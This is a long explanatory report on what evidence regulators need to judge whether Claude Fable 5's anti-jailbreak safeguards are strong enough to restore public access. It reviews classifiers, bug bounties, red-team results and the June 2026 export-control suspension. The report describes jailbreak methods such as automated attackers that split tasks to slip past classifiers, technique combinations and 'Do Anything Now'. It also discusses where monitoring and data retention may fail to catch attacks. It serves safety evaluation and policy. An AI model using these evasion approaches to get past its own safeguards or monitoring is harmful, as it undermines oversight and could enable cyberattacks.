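# What evidence can show regulators that an AI model's safeguards resist jailbreaks well enough to restore public access

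## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what a regulator needs to know

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards and produce output the developer meant to block. Jailbreaks have existed as long as public chatbots, and for years most caused nothing worse than embarrassment. They became more dangerous as models got good at finding and exploiting software flaws. With such a model, the safeguards may be the only thing preventing an anonymous user from using it as a very capable hacking tool.

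The central case is Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anyone who removed Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, though the test lacked some of a real browser's defences. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable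 model, succeeded in 8.8%.

On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls over a reported jailbreak, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a bakery chain puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to reveal a recipe. As a precaution, the chain also blocks questions about ovens. One customer rewords a question and learns the baking temperature for a sponge, which any cookbook prints. Another invents an allergy and gets the full recipe for the lemon cake, but the same story fails for every other cake. A third person finds a paragraph that, pasted in front of any question, makes the chatbot reveal every recipe the chain owns. All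 three people have jailbroken the chatbot, but the harm to the bakery ranges from none for the sponge temperature to the exposure of all its recipes.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts jailbreaks in much the same way. A minor jailbreak unblocks something that the developer blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new trick for each step of an attack.

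Sources differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the word to added text that draws out forbidden answers to many requests, even in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a passage that early ChatGPT users could attach to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. Anthropic's system card defines the term within a single field, as a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. A regulator can therefore conclude little from a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak without knowing which tasks they tried.

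Jailbreaks also differ in how long they hold. Some work for a single question and answer, while others last through a long stretch of agentic work, in which the model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. CNAS treats this "depth" as a separate measure from breadth. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first reply is much less useful to the attacker than one that lasts.

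### The layers of protection

"Safeguards" here means all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful output from a model. Developers combine several kinds because no single one is reliable, an approach that Anthropic and others call defence in depth.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers of early language models relied almost entirely on this training, and users got past it easily.

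Developers then added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and block what they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. To train the system, Anthropic collected examples of harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and kept adding attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it believed these make widespread abuse possible.

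When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, the app sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a block and a stated reason by default, but can opt in to the fallback. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests. Uplift means what an attacker can do with a model that existing tools would not allow. The argument depends on the classifiers continuing to work, but the tests measured ordinary use, without attempts to evade the safeguards, so they don't show what a determined attacker could do.

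Access controls determine who may use each version. Examples include Glasswing membership and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use Opus 4.8 for work that Fable 5 blocks.

Monitoring is the last safeguard and detects misuse after the fact. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparable later models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and use it only for safety purposes. Stored traffic lets analysts spot misuse across many requests from one account, even when each request looks innocent by itself. The company thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. By that reasoning, the classifiers' role is to slow attackers down enough for monitoring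 to catch them.

If two filters each miss one harmful request in a hundred, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in ten thousand. But an attacker looks for a phrasing that fools both, so multiplying the error rates will usually overstate how much protection the second filter adds. Testers therefore need to measure that protection on the whole system.

### The safety margin and its price

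Some harmful requests look innocent and some innocent ones look harmful, so a classifier will make both kinds of mistake wherever the developer sets its threshold. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the developer chooses to block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small rise in the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks affects many ordinary users. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If widening the safety margin raises those rates to 99% and 4%, the classifier stops 40 more harmful requests and about 30,000 more harmless ones.

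For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It said that it had put robustness and coverage first to release the model sooner, and that precision would have to improve later. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including those who never ask about security or biology, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards block a security engineer.

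A wide safety margin also changes what a jailbreak report means. An attacker who gets past the classifier may only get answers to requests within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway, so researchers can bypass the safeguards without getting anything dangerous from the model. But the developer decides where the margin ends and real danger begins, and it has an interest in finding that a jailbreak stayed within the margin. A regulator who accepts the developer's description of a jailbreak as "minor" is also accepting its judgment about where the danger begins.

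### Dual use: one flaw, two kinds of reader

Legitimate and harmful uses are unusually hard to separate in cybersecurity, because people search for a flaw in the same way whether they plan to repair it or break in through it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in Firefox 150. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran the model on its own live code, where it could chain several lesser bugs together and write code to test whether an intruder could exploit them. If an intruder had carried out either exercise, it would have been the first stage of an attack.

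After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
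| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; blocks are likely to be false positives |

The two middle rows are the difficult ones. A penetration test is legitimate when the client has permitted it, but the text of a request can't establish that, since anybody can claim to have permission. Anthropic ties any loosening of the high-risk category to better access controls because a classifier that can assess the task still has no good way to assess the person requesting it.

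Finding vulnerabilities appears in both rows because Anthropic classifies it by what other models can do. The company intends to block Fable 5 from finding very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts identify, but to let it find those that many available models can find, because it believes defenders gain more from these discoveries than attackers do. It acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from published vulnerability reports and patches, so it blocks automatic exploit generation. This distinction is sensible, but each time a rival releases a stronger model, some of what was high-risk becomes low-risk, even if Fable 5 has not changed.

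### What the evidence has to answer

A government deciding whether to restore public access to such a model needs to know how hard the safeguards are to break, what a successful jailbreak gives the user, how soon the developer notices and fixes it, and who has checked all of this.

Safeguards can almost always be broken, so the useful measure is how much effort that takes, in hours, skill and number of attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required varies enormously. The expert time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The effort can also fall as attack methods improve, so any estimate applies only to the methods available when it was made. In February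 2026 UK AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that refines an attack using only the system's outward responses, and CNAS credits it with opening an era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover.

Even a clever jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model then does only what a free tool already does. To judge the gain, regulators need tests of other models on the same task and some idea of whether the jailbreak provides one useful answer or help with a whole operation.

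Speed of repair matters because the first line of defence is designed to hold only temporarily. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Classifiers that hold for days protect the public only if someone is monitoring them and a repair can follow in about the same time. Evidence of this consists of detection records, channels for outside reports, and proof that the repair works on variants of the attack as well as on the original wording. A red-teaming score, which comes from paid or invited attempts to break a system's safeguards, is a different kind of evidence.

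How far a regulator can rely on the other answers depends partly on who has checked the safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card and published UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 there as an extract. Outside testers with enough time and access can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to look for.

The US Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and later lifted them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and ExecutiveGov notes that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such models shows what an attacker could gain from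 a jailbreak, but not how hard the jailbreak would be. UK AISI tests safeguards directly and works with developers to strengthen them.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, used Mythos, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists it among those affected by the controls. The NSA's formal role comes from the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and has the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section setting out these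 measures authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It contains no procedure for handling a jailbreak discovered after release, a situation the government faced ten days after the order.

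## Attack tests before launch: the record for Fable 5

When the government acted on 12 June, the most detailed public evidence about Fable 5's safeguards was a chapter of the system card from three days earlier. In it, Anthropic describes attempts by its own staff, hired specialists, contest participants and UK AISI to get past the cyber safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but several found narrower ones.

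Most of the testers worked on the same set of realistic offensive tasks, written by Anthropic, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or a worm, and compromising a target system. Some tasks need only a few tool calls, while others need a long interaction. Anthropic set the difficulty so that models like Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete the tasks, because then a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. A tester who gets Fable 5 to complete one has therefore shown that someone can evade the block, but not that an attacker would gain anything an older model couldn't provide.

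Many testers attacked a stand-in instead of Fable 5 itself: Opus 4.8, fitted with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions, later for some multi-step work |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
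| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Not stated | No task completed |
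| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single-turn requests |

### UK AISI's partial jailbreak

UK AISI received the final launch version of the safeguards and attacked them by hand, with automated methods and with the help of cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days, they extended it to agentic tasks, where the model sometimes used its tools to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and were still modifying the attack to achieve this when Anthropic released the model.

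A run can do harm even if the model stops partway through. A skilled intruder who gets the three hardest steps of an attack from the model can do the rest by hand, but a novice is stuck once the model stops. Safeguards that only interrupt long tasks therefore protect best against novices.

The institute warned that the hours it spent don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because it had a compressed testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. The testing time is therefore not evidence that the safeguards are weak, even though a jailbreak took only hours, or that they are strong, even though they held out longer than those of an OpenAI model the institute had tested in April.

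The partial result still matters because attackers can build on it. Anthropic reported that in an earlier collaboration, government testers from CAISI and UK AISI built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. A jailbreak that already works for some steps of a task is a natural starting point for such a system.

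### The bug bounty, the vendors and the automated attacker

The largest number of attempts came from a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic ran it with Gray Swan, which hosts AI red-teaming competitions. Participants worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models for help, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work.

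The public contest used the Opus 4.8 stand-in. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours of effort. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones. Two jailbreaks succeeded, both on simpler, more dual-use tasks, and each needed a reframing specific to its task. The private contest used Fable 5 itself and produced no jailbreaks. It was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep participants interested.

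Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about the bounty. Participants had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and the short duration kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 low. The stand-in also had its own probe, trained on the same data but applied to a different model's activations. The lack of automation is probably the most serious gap, since government testers had already used automated search to break Anthropic's safeguards.

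Anthropic's internal test partly fills that gap. Its automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 that complies with harmful requests and tries to steer another model through a short cyber task. When a classifier blocks the attacker, it can roll back or start again, which lets it split the task into smaller pieces as a real attacker might. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, under their default safeguards, against 5% with Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence in the chapter that Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to get past than those of earlier models. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and dual-use. At launch it gave the example of encrypting files on a remote server.

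However, Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so the classifiers may do better against attackers of that kind than against others.

Among the outside companies, Trajectory Labs got furthest. On the stand-in, it found a strategy that exploited a vulnerability in Firefox, a much more serious task than those broken in the bounty. The strategy required custom software around the model and many attempts. Trajectory had developed it against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. The company also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks. It then spent about five days using Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated method, which produced some single-turn answers and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

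10a Labs tried established jailbreak techniques on a ransomware task and failed. It noticed that the classifiers reacted to the pattern of the operation once enough pieces of it had appeared, as well as to suspicious words. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

### The January result

A thousand hours of attack testing without a universal jailbreak looked impressive partly because of an earlier Anthropic study. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of classifier systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's two-stage cyber classifiers follow the same general design.

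The study offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to find a single technique that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half that model's score. Grading for content was necessary because tricks that fool a classifier often make the answer worse. Two attacks that split up and disguised text lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

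The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, no one got passing answers to all eight questions. One attack, which took its discoverer 30 hours, got answers to more than five of the eight and so qualified as a "high-risk vulnerability".

Whether the tests found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Early in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The high-risk attack got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, so it arguably qualifies. The researchers reported no universal jailbreaks because they counted only attacks that got answers to all eight.

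The final system may well have been better than the preceding design, a cascade of two classifiers without the probe, but a single high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries also can't establish that. The preceding design had five in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time by chance.

The most useful evidence for a regulator is in a footnote about that preceding system. In those 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The contest, despite its size, had missed weaknesses that better-equipped people could find.

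A month after the study appeared, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

### How much "none found" proves

A test that finds no universal jailbreaks can still put an upper bound on the rate at which testers would find them. If discoveries are independent and occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

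A test of 1,000 hours therefore gives an upper bound of about 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of attempts by the public would yield about 30 universal jailbreaks on average. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the bounty can't show that. Lowering the bound to one discovery per 10,000 hours would require 30,000 hours of testing with no discoveries.

Ten thousand hours of attack testing isn't much for a public product. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model available to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million people used it and one in 10,000 of them spent an hour trying to jailbreak it, that would add up to 10,000 hours.

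The same method gives upper bounds for the other bounty results. Two task-specific jailbreaks in 1,000 hours are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per 1,000 hours. The evidence for Fable 5 itself is thinner. With no successes in 2,000 private submissions, the success rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

These bounds apply to future attackers only if they resemble the people in the test and work under the same conditions, which is unlikely. Skill is the most obvious difference. A contest's total hours include both beginners and experts, and most may come from people who would never succeed. UK AISI's team got a single-turn jailbreak within hours, although that result isn't directly comparable to the bounty's because the bounty required whole tasks.

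Total hours also don't show how long each person worked. In the January study, the person who found the one universal jailbreak of an intermediate system estimated that it took 100 hours, and the high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier cascade took 33 hours on average. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, ten people who each spend 100 hours have a fair chance of finding one. Five hundred people who each spend two hours also total 1,000 hours, but they have almost no chance. A regulator should therefore ask for the longest individual efforts as well as the total.

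The window for testing before launch was short, and UK AISI was still improving its attack on release day, so a test that ended a few weeks later might have had a different result. Attackers also learn from each other and from published methods. What attackers achieved in January, before UK AISI's automated attack was public, is therefore weak evidence of what they could achieve in the same number of hours in June.

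Testers spent most of the bounty hours attacking the Opus 4.8 stand-in. Trajectory needed five days to adapt its Firefox attack, which shows that even an update to the same safeguards can change the result, in that case in the defender's favour. An update can also introduce a vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error keeps traffic from reaching it.

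Some of the differences make the public less dangerous than the testers. Contest participants had permission to attack and a financial reason to keep going, while a real attacker risks losing their account. Developers can also fix a weakness once they learn of it, which lowers the rate of later discoveries. The figure of 30 is therefore the number of discoveries the bounty result would still allow under simplified assumptions, not a forecast.

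### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The unnamed partner in the system card found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks. UK AISI tested the same launch version and got answers to single-turn cyber questions within hours. The most likely reason for the difference is that the partner's jailbreak test used known techniques, which Anthropic could have studied beforehand, while UK AISI's red-teamers developed a new one for this system.

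Fixed lists of attacks do have advantages for a regulator. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that when organisations use their own informal collections, they can't reproduce each other's results or justify their coverage to auditors and regulators. It has published a method for building fixed lists that assigns each single-turn attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates a model. Testers run the system with and without the attack to measure how much it weakens the safeguards. MLCommons describes the release as groundwork and not yet as a benchmark.

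Two informal collections of jailbreaks gave different results on Fable 5. The partner cited in the system card had no success with 30 public techniques. 0DIN, which keeps its own catalogue of jailbreaks, reported 11 that worked within hours of the model's release, before the suspension cut its testing short. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a technique can work on one kind of request and fail on another. But a regulator who saw only one would get a misleading impression.

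The research non-profit FAR.AI greatly expanded its list by combining techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) started from 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources. In July, after Fable 5's return, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. It called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as biology or cyber. None was universal on Fable 5. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert-guided ones were, so expertise raised the share of universal combinations from about 6% to 77%.

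The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones were a fair sample, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000, could work on Fable 5. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000 with FAR.AI's tools, and adds that this figure does not certify that the model is safe. The estimate applies only to this kind of search, because the researchers deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's replies to improve the next attempt.

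In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Another AI model attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. The fixed attacks disguised each request with ready-made templates. The strongest adaptive attack tried several wordings, scored the replies and refined the most promising wordings. Five AI judges from different companies then assessed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful.

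| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Repeated rewording after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) |
| Search over many wordings | 8.52% | 5.02% |

On Fable 5, the adaptive search succeeded more than 100 times as often per attempt as the fixed templates. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because each request went through six templates and each counted as a separate attempt. The templates produced 17 successes, so they succeeded on at most 17 of the 7,826 requests, or 0.22%. The search succeeded on 393, which is at least 23 times as often per request. About half of the search's apparent successes on Fable 5 came at the first step of refinement.

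The cybersecurity results are more relevant to the government's concern in June than the overall rate of 5%. The search succeeded on only 4 of roughly 730 cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, compared with 83 to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, where 21.7% of the search and persuasion attempts succeeded. This pattern agrees with Anthropic's own tests, in which the cyber safeguards held up much better than those of the older model. The company had concentrated its new safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

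Part of Fable 5's advantage came from how often it didn't answer. It replied to 56.1% of the search and persuasion attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that much of the difference under search reflects refusals rather than greater resistance once the model engages. A refusal is a good outcome for public safety, but Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives after launch. If those changes make Fable 5 answer more often, they could remove some of this protection, so Anthropic would need to repeat the adaptive tests after each one.

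The success rates also depend on the judges. In the first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, a majority of three judges counted 702 harmful replies from Fable 5 and put its worst rate at 6.1%. With the stricter panel of five, the figures fell to 620 and 5.0%. On the search and persuasion attempts alone, the rate for Fable 5 ranges from 4.45% if one judge's vote is enough to 0.82% if all five must agree. No one has checked the judgments by hand on a large scale. The study also didn't simulate a full production system, where output filters and monitoring would lower an attacker's success further.

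Franco later added Fable 5.1, the next version, and the results show how quickly a test can go out of date. A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.63% of requests, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5, though the size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a different attacker model. Attacks involving cybersecurity still succeeded only about 1% of the time under both search and persuasion. A regulator who relied on the Fable 5 results would have had a roughly accurate view of the new version's cybersecurity safeguards but would have misjudged its safeguards against several other kinds of harm.

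### Anthropic's reply: layered defence and monitoring

When the government ordered the suspension over a jailbreak that Amazon had reported, Anthropic defended the strategy it had announced at launch, which was to keep jailbreaks narrow or costly and catch the rest through monitoring. It didn't claim that its safeguards were unbreakable, but maintained that this strategy made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

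A narrow jailbreak therefore didn't contradict Anthropic's case for releasing the model. UK AISI had found one before launch, and the company had published the finding.

The 12 June statement also cites thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams. The system card accounts for only part of that. Its robustness chapter lists roughly 1,000 hours for the public bounty and some days of work by UK AISI and the outside companies. It gives no hours for Anthropic's own staff and names no US government tester. A regulator would need a breakdown by tester, system and method before giving the claim of thousands of hours any more weight.

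Monitoring is the weaker part of the argument. The tests in the chapter measured whether people could get past the blocks, but the testers did not also try to avoid detection. The tests also produced no figures for how long Anthropic would take to detect an attack and close the account, although the company's case depends on that speed. A direct test would have red-teamers use a working jailbreak through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and record how much they achieved before someone stopped them.

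The 30-day retention rule supplied the data for monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of what the company hoped to find in it: hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, sent in case one gets through, or the larger pattern of an espionage or extortion campaign. The rule mainly affected organisations that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It could therefore delete the early traces of an attack spread over several months, unless its systems had already flagged them.

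Anthropic used this kind of evidence to dispute an early jailbreak claim. Shortly after launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals without defeating the separate classifiers. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only public information. It also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

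Such a review can reveal things that no pre-launch test can, since it covers what real users do. But monitoring can miss the same disguised requests that fool a classifier, so finding no misuse doesn't prove there was none. Anthropic carried out the review itself, and SecurityWeek reports no figures for how much traffic it covered. Outside testers could plant known attacks in the traffic and measure what share the reviewers find.

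Customers objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with the launch of Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the change as a response to their privacy concerns. Some organisations can now use Fable with zero data retention again. For those customers, Anthropic would need separate evidence that it can still detect an attack spread over many requests, because the original argument relied on keeping the requests long enough to compare them.

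## The Amazon report and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for two days when the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of its safeguards. Amazon had no obvious interest in undermining the model, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

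It isn't clear who wanted the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suspects that officials asked only whether Amazon could get any information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5. The answer was bound to be yes, because UK AISI had already done it before launch and Anthropic had published the result.

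The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day, trying to get it to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switched off both models that night.

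By Sunday, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. On Monday they met officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The controls were still in force on Wednesday 17 June, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended the same meeting as President Trump at the G7 summit in France.

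### A licence rule that shut out everyone

The letter's central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter didn't directly order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Seattle as well as one in Toronto, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal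 report quoted by thezvi, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant the model couldn't stay available.

The stated reason was the risk of diversion. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions behind the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that specific exports need a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

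Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department had also said in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the government exceeded its powers.

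The letter named a risk but included no facts that Anthropic could respond to. The department used an "is informed" letter, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes as a private notice, often sent to chip exporters about specific customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he identified CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing gives no results from that evaluation.

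Evidence about a jailbreak addresses only part of the stated concern. A foreign intelligence service could gain these capabilities by breaking Fable 5's safeguards or by obtaining Mythos 5 through one of Anthropic's partners. The order covered both models, but the Amazon finding can't explain why it included Mythos 5, which had no comparable cyber safeguards to bypass.

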